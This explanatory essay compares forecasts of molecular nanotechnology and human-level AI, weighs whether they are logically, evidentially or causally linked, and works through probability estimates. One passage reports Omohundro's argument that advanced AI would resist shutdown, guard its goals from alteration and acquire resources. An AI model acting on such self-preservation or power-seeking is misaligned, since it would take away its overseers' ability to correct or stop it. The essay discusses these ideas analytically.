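# Molecular nanotechnology and advanced AI: which would arrive first, and whether the two forecasts are linked

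## What are the two forecasts, and what would count as arriving first?

Molecular nanotechnology is a proposed manufacturing method in which machines would mechanically guide molecules into place, so that every atom of the product is where its designer intended. Human-level AI is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work as well as a skilled person. Since the 1980s a small circle of engineers, philosophers and futurists has expected both, often in the same book. They have argued about which would arrive first, because either technology might speed up the other and the dangers of each might depend on whether the other already existed.

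Two forecasts can be linked logically, evidentially or causally. The link is logical if one forecast entails the other, evidential if evidence for one is also evidence for the other, and causal if one event would make the other more likely or bring it about sooner. A person can consistently accept the causal link and reject the logical one, and much of the confusion on this subject comes from mistaking one kind of link for another. Examining any of these links first requires knowing exactly what the two forecasts predict.

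### Building with positioned molecules

The nanotechnology forecast comes from K. Eric Drexler, an American engineer who published *Engines of Creation* in 1986 and the far more technical *Nanosystems* in 1992. He traces the idea to a 1959 talk by the physicist Richard Feynman, who imagined factories that build smaller factories, and so on down to machines that make products with atomic precision.

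In ordinary chemistry, the reacting molecules drift about in a liquid or gas and meet by chance. The chemist steers the result by choosing the ingredients, temperature and solvent, but still gets some unwanted products. Drexler wanted a machine to bring the molecules together instead. A positioning device would hold a reactive molecule and bring it into contact with one spot on a half-finished part. Since no other reactive molecule would be within reach, the bond should form only at that spot. Drexler called this way of making bonds mechanosynthesis.

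The Nanofactory Collaboration's *What is a Nanofactory?*, a page by researchers who hoped to build such a machine, describes the work as a cycle in which a tool approaches the part, adds or removes one or a few atoms, withdraws, reloads and returns. This would usually happen in a very high vacuum. The favoured materials are diamond and similarly stiff solids, partly because they are strong and partly because a floppy arm could not hold a molecule steady to within the width of an atom. In one reaction that Drexler has illustrated, the tool brings a small carbon fragment to the part, where it bonds. The tool then twists 90 degrees to break one half of the double bond still holding the fragment to the tool, and pulls away to break the other half.

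Enough of these cycles would yield a gear or a bearing. Such parts would then have to be assembled into a useful object, a process Drexler modelled on an ordinary factory. He described it in an exchange of letters that Baum (2003), in *Nanotechnology*, introduced for the magazine Chemical & Engineering News. Conveyors carry the parts, computers direct the work, and positioning devices of increasing size join small parts into larger ones until the product is big enough to hold. The Nanofactory Collaboration estimates that even a medical robot a few thousandths of a millimetre across might contain tens of thousands of components and many billions of atoms.

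The factory also has to be able to make more factories, because it would need so many devices. A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms. If a single device placed one atom per operation and performed a million operations a second, the rate Drexler projected, it would need more than a trillion years to finish the kilogram. To finish in 10,000 seconds, a factory would need roughly 5 × 10¹⁵ such devices running at once. No workshop could make that many one at a time, so the early devices must help make the later ones.

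Self-replication frightened people because it suggested tiny robots that escape and turn the living world into copies of themselves, the "grey goo" of newspaper stories. Drexler, in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, answered that molecular manufacturing is simpler and more efficient without self-replicating machines. By then he had in mind a nanofactory, a fixed installation, perhaps the size of a desktop appliance, that makes large products with atomic precision and can make the parts of another nanofactory if someone orders them. It would need cooling, and it would run on electricity and a simple feedstock such as natural gas or acetylene, so none of its machinery would have to move around gathering materials from the environment.

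Drexler's terms changed along with his design, which still causes confusion. He introduced the word "nanotechnology" in the mid-1980s for this one proposal. Researchers and funders then applied it to almost any work at the scale of a few nanometres (billionths of a metre), including carbon nanotubes and new coatings, and Drexler moved on to "molecular manufacturing" and later to "atomically precise manufacturing", or APM. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that reviewed the field, distinguishes APM from the molecular nanotechnology of *Engines of Creation*, which relied on small mobile "assemblers". Drexler told its staff that he considers his analysis of the earlier version more uncertain than his analysis of APM, and that APM does not include a universal assembler able to make any possible object. Most other writing uses "molecular nanotechnology" for both.

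Two routes might lead to a nanofactory. The soft path starts from proteins and DNA, which fold and join themselves into precise shapes in water, and uses them to build crude positioning machines. Those machines would build better ones, until the machinery could work outside water. The hard path starts from scanning probe microscopes, whose fine tips can move single atoms. IBM researchers once used one to spell out their company's name in atoms. Among the scientists Open Philanthropy consulted, Drexler, the physicist Richard Jones and the neurotechnologist Adam Marblestone thought the soft path more promising, while the physicist Philip Moriarty was more enthusiastic about the hard one.

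### What the machine would have to achieve

*Nanosystems* lists the capabilities that Drexler derived from his designs. The figures below come from that list as reproduced by Open Philanthropy, whose staff said they did not fully understand the significance of many entries.

| Capability | Projected figure |
|---|---|
| Positioning of reactive molecules | to about 0.1 nanometre, roughly the width of an atom |
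| Mechanosynthesis | more than 10⁶ operations per device per second |
| Assembly of a 1 kg object | under 10⁴ seconds (2.8 hours) |
| Doubling of a production system's own capital stock | under 10⁴ seconds |
| Efficiency of computers | 10¹⁶ instructions per second per watt |
| Speed of a compact parallel computer | 10²¹ instructions per second |
| Cooling | about 10⁵ watts from a system of one cubic centimetre |
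| Tensile strength of large components | more than 5 × 10¹⁰ pascals |

Some of these entries depend on one another. For example, a computer that carries out 10²¹ instructions a second at 10¹⁶ per watt gives off 10⁵ watts, which is the heat load in the cooling entry. The doubling time has the largest consequences. With enough feedstock, power and cooling, a one-kilogram factory that doubled every 10,000 seconds would pass a thousand tonnes after twenty doublings, in a little over two days. Drexler attributes such speeds to mechanical scaling. Shrinking a moving part by a factor of a million lets it repeat its motion a million times as often, and the output per kilogram of machinery rises in the same proportion.

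Those claims are about a mature technology and set a very high standard. A researcher who studies nanotechnology strategy has proposed a more modest scale with three levels.

- **Core APM** is any system of nanoscale, atomically precise machines that mechanically assembles small molecules into useful, atomically precise products.
- **Complex APM** adds most of Drexler's engineering. The machinery is intricate and very stiff, works in a vacuum at many operations per second, and feeds larger and larger assembly systems, so that products can reach a metre or more. Machines and products need only be mostly atomically precise.
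- **Consequential APM** is complex APM that pays. It makes a wide range of complex, very high-performance products for $1,000 per kilogram or less, and it produces its own mass in product within three days.

Even the top rung is a weaker standard than the one in *Nanosystems*, since three days is about 26 times as long as 10,000 seconds. A factory that only just met it, and used all its output to expand itself, would still grow from a kilogram to a thousand tonnes in two months, unlike anything in present-day industry. A looser term, "advanced nanotechnology", covers any nanoscale machinery that can match the top rung, whether or not it is as stiff and dry as Drexler's designs.

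### Whether it could work at all

Nobody has built a nanofactory, and scientists disagree about whether anybody could. The best-known dispute is between Drexler and the chemist Richard Smalley, in the letters that Baum introduced. Smalley had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize for the discovery of fullerenes, which are hollow carbon molecules. He wrote that reading *Engines of Creation* in 1991 had started his own work in the field, but he thought that the assembler was impossible and that talk of nanotechnology's dangers threatened public support for it.

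Smalley first argued that a machine would need fingers to hold every atom involved in a reaction, and that fingers made of atoms would be too fat to fit into the space and too sticky to let go. Drexler replied that he had never proposed fingers. The atoms inside a reacting molecule stay bonded to their neighbours, so the machine only has to place the molecule. Drexler had the stronger argument on this point, and Smalley changed his. If an assembler has no fingers, Smalley wrote, it must use something like an enzyme, one of the proteins that guide reactions in living cells. He objected that the enzymes we know of work in water, and that chemistry in water cannot produce silicon crystals, steel, or most of the materials modern technology depends on.

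Drexler answered that his factories contain no enzymes. Chemists already make diamond, metals and nanotubes without them, and positional control would let machines arrange such materials precisely. If a reaction gives the wrong product, he argued, the remedy is to change the conditions or the target. In his last letter, Smalley attacked the weak point in this argument. Pushing two molecules together will usually cause some reaction, he wrote, but seldom the one you want, because the atoms have to follow a particular path through a space of many dimensions and a simple push controls only a few of them. He had never seen a convincing argument that more than a very few reactions would work reliably under mechanical control.

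The two men's real disagreement was about the length of that list, and only experiments can settle it. A long list would give Drexler most of what he wants. If the list is short, mechanosynthesis might work for a few specialised products but never support a general factory.

Official bodies have not settled the matter either. The Royal Society's *Nanotechnology offers benefits but risks must be assessed* (2003) reported on a workshop where many participants thought self-replicating nanorobots were probably physically impossible. In the study's full report, the Society said it had found no evidence for such machines in the peer-reviewed literature and no interest in them from mainstream science or industry. Open Philanthropy points out that only two pages of that report discuss them, and that those pages seem to concern the roaming assemblers described in 1986, so the dismissal may not apply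 to a fixed factory.

The American review was more careful. Congress had ordered regular assessments of the national nanotechnology programme, and the first, the National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006), included four pages on the kind of manufacturing Drexler proposed. The committee identified no specific flaw in his calculations, but declined to rely on them because the range of reactions, error rates, speed and efficiency of such systems "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". It recommended experiments to test the theory. The Nanofactory Collaboration quotes with approval another of the committee's conclusions, that simple self-assembly is unlikely to yield complex objects in large quantities because the chance of an error grows with the number of parts. This is a reason to want machines that position parts, but it isn't evidence that anyone can build them.

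There are positions in between. Physics World's *The future of nanotechnology* (2004) called visions of grey goo probably wrong but said a "radical nanotechnology" could bring great benefits. Moriarty expects mechanosynthesis to work only with a limited range of materials. Jones, who favours the soft path, doubts that it leads to the hard, dry machinery at the end of Drexler's plan. Even if the chemistry worked, the machinery might break down too often or cost too much to maintain, so complex APM could exist without consequential APM ever arriving. The absence of a known flaw in *Nanosystems* is some evidence in its favour, because critics have had since 1992 to find one, but a working demonstration of even one small part made to order would be stronger evidence.

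### The AI side

Wikipedia's *Artificial general intelligence* lists "human-level AI", "strong AI" and "full AI" as synonyms of AGI. The definition concerns what the system can do, so it leaves open how anyone builds it. A program trained on text would qualify if it could do the work, and so would a whole brain emulation, which is a scanned human brain running as a computer program.

Transformative AI is AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. It is defined only by its effects, so a collection of specialised systems might qualify even if none of them resembled a human mind, and a human-level system might not qualify if it were too expensive to use widely. Superintelligence is an intellect that vastly outperforms the best humans in practically every field. It could follow human-level AI closely, since software can work without rest and be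 copied without being retrained, but the two might also arrive years apart. None of the three terms implies that the system is aligned, meaning that it reliably pursues what its makers or humanity intend.

Some psychologists think that "general intelligence" has no clear meaning. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, Alison Gopnik of the University of California, Berkeley, denies that it exists in machines or in people. She argues that different problems call for different abilities, which can interfere with each other. Young children, for example, learn fast and flexibly, and for related reasons are poor long-term planners. This is a strong objection to the idea of a single scale of intelligence. It is a weaker objection to a definition based on work, because one can ask which jobs a system does well without assuming that a single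 ability does them all.

### Where to put the finishing line

Which technology came first can depend entirely on the threshold. At the lowest rung, core APM, nanotechnology arrived billions of years before AI, because ribosomes qualify. A ribosome, the structure in living cells that joins amino acids into proteins, is an atomically precise nanoscale machine, and the proteins it makes are atomically precise too. Some bacteria would also meet the top rung's speed requirement, since they double their mass in about ten minutes, far faster than the factory in *Nanosystems*. But no bacterium can build a laptop or a jet engine from a data file, and that versatility is what people have in mind when they worry or get excited about nanofactories.

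People also disagree about what would count as the arrival of advanced AI. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* collected three views in 2026. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, said AGI had already been achieved, but his test was an AI agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He said a hundred thousand such agents had no chance of building a company like Nvidia. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, put himself at 70 to 80 percent of the way to AGI and expected the rest within a couple of years, in a "jagged" form that would still do some simple things badly. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus rejected the framing and called large language models deeply flawed imitators.

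These men were looking at much the same systems. They disagree partly about facts, but a good deal of their disagreement is about what counts as AGI. TechRadar's *How Arthur C Clarke predicted the rise of AGI* (2026) compares two corporate definitions. OpenAI's requires a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. The one it attributes to Google is much more demanding, requiring a machine that can understand or learn any intellectual task a human being can. AI has already arrived by Huang's test, ahead of the nanofactory. On Brockman's own estimate, neither technology had met OpenAI's test when he spoke. Musser observed in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (September 2026) that the term, once confined to technical papers, had also slipped in meaning over time.

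Nanotechnology should count as having arrived when there is a working nanofactory, a machine that makes large, atomically precise products cheaply and quickly, including copies of itself. The figures of $1,000 per kilogram and three days give a fair idea of what "cheaply" and "quickly" should mean. A lesser milestone would leave out most of the consequences that make the forecast interesting. The matching milestone for AI is the ability to do nearly all intellectual work at a skilled person's level. Transformative AI and superintelligence are separate events that may come later, though transformative AI may also come earlier. The nanotechnology milestone is easier to verify, because most of what a nanofactory's owner claimed could be checked by weighing its products and timing their production. The arrival of human-level AI is likely to be disputed, as systems pass one test after another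 while critics point to the tasks they still fail. A forecast of which comes first therefore has to allow for some years of uncertainty about when human-level AI arrives.

### How the two came to travel together

The two forecasts appeared together before either modern term existed. In a 1964 BBC interview recounted by TechRadar, the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke predicted a "replicator" that could make an exact copy of anything, and machines that would completely out-think their makers. He did not explain how the replicator would work, nor did he link the two predictions.

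Drexler linked the two forecasts more closely. He was a research affiliate at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory when *Engines of Creation* appeared, and the book has a chapter on thinking machines. In a later chapter, "Engines of Destruction", he named both replicating assemblers and thinking machines as basic threats to people and to life on Earth. Many readers took up both ideas from the book.

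An early use of the term "artificial general intelligence" appears in a paper about nanotechnology, Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997). Gubrud warned that both technologies could set off an unstable arms race. He defined advanced artificial general intelligence as systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and can serve in essentially any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind. These systems would not have to be conscious or resemble humans.

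Mark Gubrud is often credited with coining the phrase "artificial general intelligence". Ben Goertzel, the AI researcher who did most to spread the term, writes in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* that he was looking for a book title in about 2002 when his colleague Shane Legg suggested it. Some years later someone showed him Gubrud's 1997 paper, which contained the earliest use he knew of. Gubrud was probably the first to write the phrase, but this is not proven, and Goertzel has asked readers to send him any earlier use.

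Gubrud treated the two technologies as separable. He noted that a factory system that runs without people can in principle build another like itself, even if it uses ordinary bulk materials and copies itself far more slowly than assemblers would. Most of the dangers he described could therefore follow from advanced AI alone, even if molecular assemblers turned out to be unworkable.

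## Are the two forecasts logically linked?

Neither forecast entails the other. Someone might build a nanofactory even if no one ever achieves human-level AI, and human-level AI might arrive even if chemistry rules out nanofactories. Gubrud had recognized this by 1997, when he traced most of the dangers he feared to AI and automated factories that would not need molecular assemblers. Many later writers have nonetheless treated the two forecasts as one, whether to accept or dismiss them.

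### The argument for independence

The argument has four steps.

1. The nanotechnology forecast is a claim about chemistry and mechanics. It is true only if enough reactions work reliably when a machine positions the molecules, and if the resulting machinery is fast, durable and cheap.
2. The AI forecast is a claim about cognition and computation. It is true only if people can build a machine that does nearly all intellectual work as well as a skilled person.
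3. One claim entails another only if the first could not be true while the second was false. These two could each be true or false whatever the other turned out to be, so neither entails the other.
4. Each forecast therefore needs its own evidence.

Drexler defines molecular nanotechnology in terms of chemistry and mechanics. As Open Philanthropy (2015) recorded it, his definition covers feedstock, devices and products, and does not mention intelligence. C&EN, which published the letters between Drexler and Smalley, described their disagreement as being about whether assemblers are physically possible, a question that even a perfect theory of the mind would not have helped them answer.

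The definition of human-level AI likewise doesn't include nanotechnology. The two forecasts seem to overlap only when someone defines one technology in terms of the other. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist, expected tiny robots in the bloodstream to scan a brain so that a computer could run it. Uploading a brain this way would require nanotechnology, but human-level AI need not be an uploaded brain.

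Superintelligence causes a similar confusion if one imagines that it could make anything. No amount of skill lets an engineer build what chemistry forbids.

Either forecast could be true without the other. Suppose that Smalley was right and very few reactions work reliably under mechanical control. AI systems could then reason better than any living chemist and still find no way to build a nanofactory. They might design new drugs and catalysts, run companies and write most of the world's software, while factories continued to cast, cut and etch materials in bulk.

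Now suppose that the list of workable reactions is long, but AI research stalls at systems that do many jobs well and cannot take over the rest. Human engineers with ordinary design software might spend most of a century working their way from DNA structures to a nanofactory. They would then have enormously powerful computers without knowing what program would make the computers intelligent. Somebody might use that power to simulate a brain, but having it doesn't logically guarantee that. The scenario is still coherent if nobody can scan a brain in enough detail, or if governments ban the attempt.

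The other two combinations are easier to picture. In one, both technologies arrive, which is the future Drexler and Kurzweil described. In the other, neither does, so nanofactories exist only as designs and AI remains a set of useful tools that need people to direct them. The same four combinations exist for any deadline, such as 2040, because a technology that is possible may still arrive after it.

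These worlds are not equally likely. The human brain is a physical object that does human-level intellectual work, so anyone who thinks a machine could never do it has to explain what the brain has that no computer could have. The living cell is weaker evidence that nanotechnology is possible, because no cell is as versatile as a nanofactory would be.

The argument's weak point is its last step, because two logically independent claims can still share evidence. Rain in one town does not entail rain in a neighboring town, yet anyone who learned that it was raining in one would expect it in the other. To show that each forecast needs its own evidence, one also has to show that success or failure in one field gives little evidence about the other, and no definition can establish that.

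### Arguing for one without the other

If a nanofactory required AI, a detailed plan for building one should include AI. *Developing Molecular Manufacturing* (Phoenix, 2005) describes a plan for building a nanofactory in detail. Chris Phoenix was director of research at the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, which wanted early study of the technology and its risks. He had presented an earlier version of the paper to a committee preparing the review ordered by the US Congress.

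Phoenix set three milestones. The first was machines that could assemble molecules precisely under digital control, which he thought researchers had almost achieved. The second was machines that could build more of their own kind, and the third was a complete system that could join their output into large products. Like Drexler, he argued that very small tools would be very fast.

Phoenix's design for controlling a nanofactory relies on spare parts, rather than AI, to keep the factory running when some of its vast number of moving parts fail. A group of eight devices with one spare is more reliable than a single device, provided that each has less than a 3 percent chance of failing in the period concerned. Several layers of such groups would bring the failure rate of the whole system close to zero with a modest increase in mass. A simple network would carry instructions down to nanoscale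 computers near the machinery. He calculated that even a deliberately primitive nanofactory might build a second one twice its size in less than a day.

Phoenix's list of useful technologies contains microscopes, imaging methods, ion etching, specially designed molecules and computers. The computers would estimate the properties of molecules, search for designs by repeated simulation and adjustment, and automate repetitive operations. AI is not on the list, but he called the list partial and did not claim that AI would be useless. At least one leading advocate could therefore describe the whole route without relying on AI.

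Phoenix treated the route's feasibility as an open question about chemistry. Replying to an essay in the magazine The Scientist, Phoenix wrote that nobody knew what range of products a nanoscale chemical system could make, and that being unsure was an appropriate scientific position.

Writers on AI have also made arguments that do not depend on nanotechnology. *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems would tend to improve themselves, protect their goals from alteration, resist being switched off and acquire resources. Omohundro assumed only that such a system has goals and chooses the actions most likely to achieve them. His example was a chess machine whose sole goal is to win as many games as possible. It wins no games while it is switched off, so it has a reason to stop people from switching it off. Whether or not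 this reasoning is sound, it applies to a machine with ordinary chips as well as to one built by a nanofactory.

He also did not think AI would need hardware made by molecular manufacturing. He expected the existing trend in computing to produce machines with roughly the capacity of a human brain by about 2020 or 2030, and thought cleverer methods might bring AI sooner.

### Strong causes without entailment

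In November 2007, Omohundro nevertheless told a meeting of the Foresight Institute, the organisation Drexler founded to promote nanotechnology, that whichever technology came first would probably lead to the other within a few years. He argued that nanofactories would supply enough computing power to model the brain directly, and that AI would solve the last problems in building a nanofactory. He concluded that people had to think about the two technologies together.

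Omohundro's prediction is a very strong causal claim, but it is compatible with complete logical independence between the two forecasts. He assumed that both technologies are possible and that intelligence can overcome any remaining obstacles. If the necessary chemical reactions do not exist, AI could arrive and no nanofactory would follow. Anyone who accepts his prediction must therefore also believe that those reactions exist, which no fact about AI can establish.

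Let A stand for "human-level AI arrives by 2040" and N for "a nanofactory arrives by 2040". If A entailed N, the probability of N given A would be 1, and no discovery about molecules could lower it. An evidential link is weaker and exists whenever learning that A is true should raise or lower the probability one gives to N, by any amount. A causal link exists if bringing A about would make N more likely than preventing A would.

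A causal link between two events usually makes one evidence about the other. Anyone who thinks AI would speed up nanotechnology should expect a nanofactory sooner on learning that AI has arrived. Two events can also be evidence for each other when neither affects the other but both have a common cause. Cheaper computing might be such a cause, because it helps chemists simulate molecules and helps AI developers train larger systems. Someone who saw the two fields advance together could then wrongly conclude that one was driving the other.

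### What bundling does to the odds

In April 2000, Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, warned in *Wired* magazine that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology threatened to make humans an endangered species. His article, *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), reached far beyond futurists. Kurzweil (2000) replied that October in *Promise + Peril*, noting that Joy had combined the three fields under one label, "GNR".

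Kurzweil combined similar predictions into a hopeful forecast. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he predicted that in 2045 self-improving machine intelligence would begin to make technological change too fast for unaided people to follow. Richard Jones, the physicist who favours the soft path, examined this forecast twenty years later in *The slow road to digital matter*. He observed that it also depends on nanotechnology to give intelligent machines control over the physical world. Kurzweil had expected "full molecular nanotechnology" in about 2025 and superhuman AI in 2029.

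It is reasonable to discuss several technologies together, especially if they pose similar dangers, but each needs its own probability, and they may not succeed or fail together. The chance that all of them arrive cannot be higher than the chance of the least likely one. If, for illustration, human-level AI has an 80 percent chance of arriving this century and a nanofactory has a 50 percent chance, the chance of both is at most 50 percent. It is 40 percent if the two are independent, and could be as low as 30 percent if they tend to exclude each other. A story that contains both may feel more convincing than either forecast alone because each technology makes the other easier to imagine, but adding a second technology cannot make the forecast more probable.

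People make the opposite mistake when one forecast is refuted. Using the same illustrative figures and assuming independence, suppose that chemists prove a nanofactory impossible. The package is then certainly false, but the chance of human-level AI is still 80 percent. Someone who learned only that the package had failed, and not which part, should lower the chance of AI to about 67 percent. Critics who know that nanotechnology was the part that failed, but still lower their estimate for AI because it was in the same package, are ignoring information they have.

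Believers can make the mistake of treating the forecasts as a package too. Jones noticed that people in Silicon Valley treat rapid progress in AI as evidence that Kurzweil's whole prediction is on schedule. But by the end of 2025 nobody had built the nanofactory that was due by then, and good results from language models do not change the fact that the timetable failed there. Kurzweil's date for superhuman AI has not yet been tested.

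The nanotechnology forecast combines separate claims about whether radical nanotechnology is possible and which design would achieve it. The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) quotes Jones as believing that people will develop a radical nanotechnology, "but not necessarily along the path proposed by Drexler". Jones accepts that living cells prove such machinery can exist, and thinks it may have to work more like they do. If stiff diamond machinery proved unworkable, Drexler's design would fail, but softer designs would remain possible, though they might not be good enough to make a nanofactory.

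### Does the failed nanotechnology forecast count against AI?

Some critics accept that the two claims are logically separate but argue that the same people made both. The science writer Philip Ball, in *Techno-pipe dreams*, compares recent warnings about superintelligence with the alarm that Joy raised in 2000. At that time, nanotechnology was expected to either save the world or end it, and AI did not seem to be getting very far. People feared grey goo then much as they fear superintelligent AI now. Urbanomic's *Parallel Minds* suggests that the public may have turned to AI partly because Drexler's machines never appeared.

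Some people have believed both forecasts. Jones attended the Foresight Institute's weekend meeting in San Francisco in 2005, two years before Omohundro spoke there. In *The enduring appeal of superintelligence, superabundance, and eternal life*, a review of Adam Becker's book *More Everything Forever*, he recalls meeting Drexler and other well-known futurists. He says most of those present expected a quick engineering effort to bring material abundance and end old age, after which humanity would merge with intelligent machines or be surpassed by them. Becker's book treats present hopes for AI as part of an older faith in salvation by technology. The title of Farrell's (2025) review of the book, *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, expresses the same view.

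Garfinkel (2022) argued for a more limited conclusion and gave more detailed evidence. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* discusses how much weight to give Eliezer Yudkowsky's opinion. Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom did more than anyone to spread the fear that misaligned AI could destroy humanity, and by 2022 Yudkowsky thought it almost certain to kill everyone. In 1999 he had been nearly as alarmed about nanotechnology. He pointed to machines that could make any DNA sequence and probes that could position single atoms, and guessed that molecular nanotechnology would arrive "no later than 2010". He thought its deliberate misuse virtually certain.

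This case is relevant because in both warnings Yudkowsky expected an emerging technology to cause human extinction soon, and was much more confident of it than most people. Garfinkel concluded that readers should defer to Yudkowsky on AI no more than to any other intelligent person who has studied the subject for a long time. He thought the arguments about AI deserved serious attention, and did not claim that the failed forecast refutes them. He also said that he had selected bad predictions, and that a full survey would make Yudkowsky look better.

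Defenders of Yudkowsky replied that he was about 20 when he made the prediction and had long since disowned everything he wrote before 2002. Both points matter, but the prediction is still part of his record. A more important question is whether he identified the mistake in his reasoning and now avoids it. His defenders think he did, citing his later writing about bias and probability, but Garfinkel was not persuaded.

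How much a failed forecast in one field should lower trust in forecasts in another depends on why it failed. Jones sorts the explanations for nanotechnology's slow progress into three kinds. One is political. Many of Drexler's supporters say that established scientists blocked the work and took the money for ordinary materials science. If they are right, the forecasters misjudged institutions but may have been right about the technology. Jones finds this explanation unconvincing because American scientific quarrels could not have stopped laboratories in China or Europe.

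Jones gives more credit to the view that the theorists underestimated the practical difficulties. That would be a serious warning about AI, since people who mistake a plausible design for a nearly finished machine could easily do so again in another field. He also thinks Drexler took the wrong lessons from biology. At the scale of a cell's machinery, heat shakes everything, surfaces stick strongly together and water is so viscous that inertia hardly matters. Jones thinks designs borrowed from mechanical engineering suit those conditions badly. If this was the main error, it has little bearing on AI, because software designers don't have to deal with those conditions.

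The inference also weakens as people depend less on forecasters. In 2000 an outsider who believed in either technology was mostly trusting somebody's arguments, so a poor forecasting record was a good reason to believe less. Today anyone can give an AI system a task and check the answer. Jones, who has little patience with predictions of the Singularity, says that nobody can doubt the huge progress in AI over the past twenty years, and that progress towards Drexler's nanotechnology over the same period has been close to zero. Someone who had used the nanotechnology record in 2005 to predict a similar standstill in AI would have been badly wrong.

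The same people's forecasts about AI are a more direct test of their judgement, and some of these were also poor. Garfinkel notes that in 2001 Yudkowsky's small institute expected its own AI to surpass human beings between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. Powerful AI came later, from large companies using methods the institute had not planned to use. That forecast is a better reason to discount his views on AI timing than the one about nanotechnology.

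The record of nanotechnology forecasts counts most against predictions that AI would quickly produce a nanofactory, because those predictions depend on how hard molecular manufacturing is, which the early enthusiasts misjudged. It counts least against claims about what current AI systems can do, which can be tested without relying on anyone's reputation. Predictions about how AI will develop fall in between, because they combine measurements with the kind of judgement that failed for nanotechnology.

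Not everyone who compares the two fields sees nanotechnology as a failure. *Nanotechnology was the AI of the 2000s. What can we learn?* separates the public image of tiny mechanical builders from the chemistry done under the same name. The builders never appeared, but the chemistry helped produce better television screens and the fatty particles that carry mRNA vaccines into cells, and nanoscale manufacturing made the chips on which AI now runs. The writer, who studied nanotechnology as a student, says the essay does not predict that AI will fail, but argues that AI's public image may be harder to shed because the name itself suggests a thinking machine.

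This is a sensible warning about publicity, but it relies on the broad meaning of "nanotechnology". A vaccine particle that assembles itself in liquid is not a step towards proving that a nanofactory can work. The field has produced useful products even though its most famous forecast has not come true, but that history doesn't help us estimate whether the forecast will come true later.

### How an AI forecast can move a nanotechnology forecast

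The researcher who proposed the three-level scale of core, complex and consequential APM published a rough estimate in 2022 that illustrates the difference between entailment and causation. The question was whether advanced nanotechnology, meaning any nanoscale machinery that matches the top of that scale, would arrive by 2040. For the case in which transformative AI comes first, the calculation used three guesses:

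- a 16 percent chance that transformative AI arrives by 2040
- a 50 percent chance that advanced nanotechnology is possible in principle
- a 40 percent chance that, if both of those are true, someone develops advanced nanotechnology between the arrival of transformative AI and 2040.

Multiplying the three probabilities gives 0.16 × 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.032, or about 3 percent. The researcher added a 1 to 2 percent chance that advanced nanotechnology arrives by 2040 without transformative AI before it, for a total of 4 to 5 percent. These guesses were very unstable, and the feasibility figure alone drifted between about 20 and 70 percent, so the way the estimate is broken down is more useful than the total.

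The 50 percent is a general estimate of the chance that nanotechnology is possible. Strictly, the calculation needs that chance given that transformative AI arrives by 2040. Using the general figure assumes logical independence, meaning that the arrival of AI reveals nothing about what chemistry allows. The 40 percent covers the causal link, meaning how much AI would help and how quickly. Even in 2022, about two thirds of the total probability came from futures in which AI arrives first.

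The 16 percent estimate is the most out of date. Brockman gave no probability with his forecast of AGI within a couple of years, and AGI is not quite the same as transformative AI, so turning his forecast into a new estimate requires judgement. A reader who found him mostly convincing might replace 16 percent with 80 percent, while a more cautious reader might choose 50. The table leaves the other two guesses unchanged. It starts with the original 1.5 percent chance of nanotechnology arriving without AI before it, and reduces that in proportion to the falling probability of a future without transformative AI.

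| Chance of transformative AI by 2040 | Nanotechnology by 2040, after AI | Nanotechnology by 2040, without AI first | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% (the 2022 guess) | 3.2% | 1.5% | 4.7% |
| 50% | 10.0% | 0.9% | 10.9% |
| 80% | 16.0% | 0.4% | 16.4% |
| 95% | 19.0% | 0.1% | 19.1% |

Moving from 16 to 80 percent makes a nanofactory by 2040 about three and a half times as likely, even without any new progress in chemistry or in placing atoms by machine. The true increase might be larger, because if AI arrives well before 2040, it has more time to help, and the 40 percent guess should rise too. If that guess were 60 percent, the middle column for a confident AI forecaster would show 24 percent instead of 16.

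The total in this calculation also cannot exceed the 50 percent chance that advanced nanotechnology is possible at all, however likely transformative AI is and however much it helps. A chemist who agreed with Smalley might put that chance at 5 percent. With an 80 percent chance of transformative AI, the contribution from futures in which AI comes first would then fall from 16 percent to 1.6 percent. Two people who agree about AI could therefore give forecasts for nanotechnology that differ by a factor of ten.

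Disagreement about unaided human progress now affects the total much less. One critic of the 2022 estimate thought the chance of advanced nanotechnology by 2040 without transformative AI was below one in ten thousand, because no existing research programme leads there. Accepting that criticism would have cut the original total by about a third, from 4.7 to 3.2 percent. For someone who gives transformative AI an 80 percent chance, it cuts the total only from 16.4 to 16 percent. A laboratory demonstration that many different reactions work reliably under mechanical control would have a much larger effect. It would raise the 50 percent estimate, and perhaps the 40 percent one, without changing the AI forecast.

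## Would nanotechnology bring human-level AI sooner?

A nanofactory built before human-level AI would probably bring that AI sooner, because it could make computers that are far more efficient than today's. It might also make probes fine enough to record a living brain at work, which would help anyone trying to copy one. But AI developers have already made a lot of progress with conventionally made chips and without such probes. The time a nanofactory could save depends on how much work remains when the first one starts running.

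### What a nanocomputer would add

Drexler projected computers that execute 10¹⁶ instructions per second per watt. The list of his projections that Open Philanthropy reproduced also describes their logic gates, the tiny switches that carry out a computer's operations. Each gate would fill about 10⁻²⁶ cubic metres, a cube roughly two nanometres on a side, and would give off less than 10⁻²¹ joules when it switched. It would switch in about a tenth of a nanosecond, which is no faster than the transistors in today's chips, so the gain would come from running vastly more gates at once on the same power. The design is demanding because erasing one bit of information at room temperature releases at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so gates that give off less must avoid erasing most of the information they handle.

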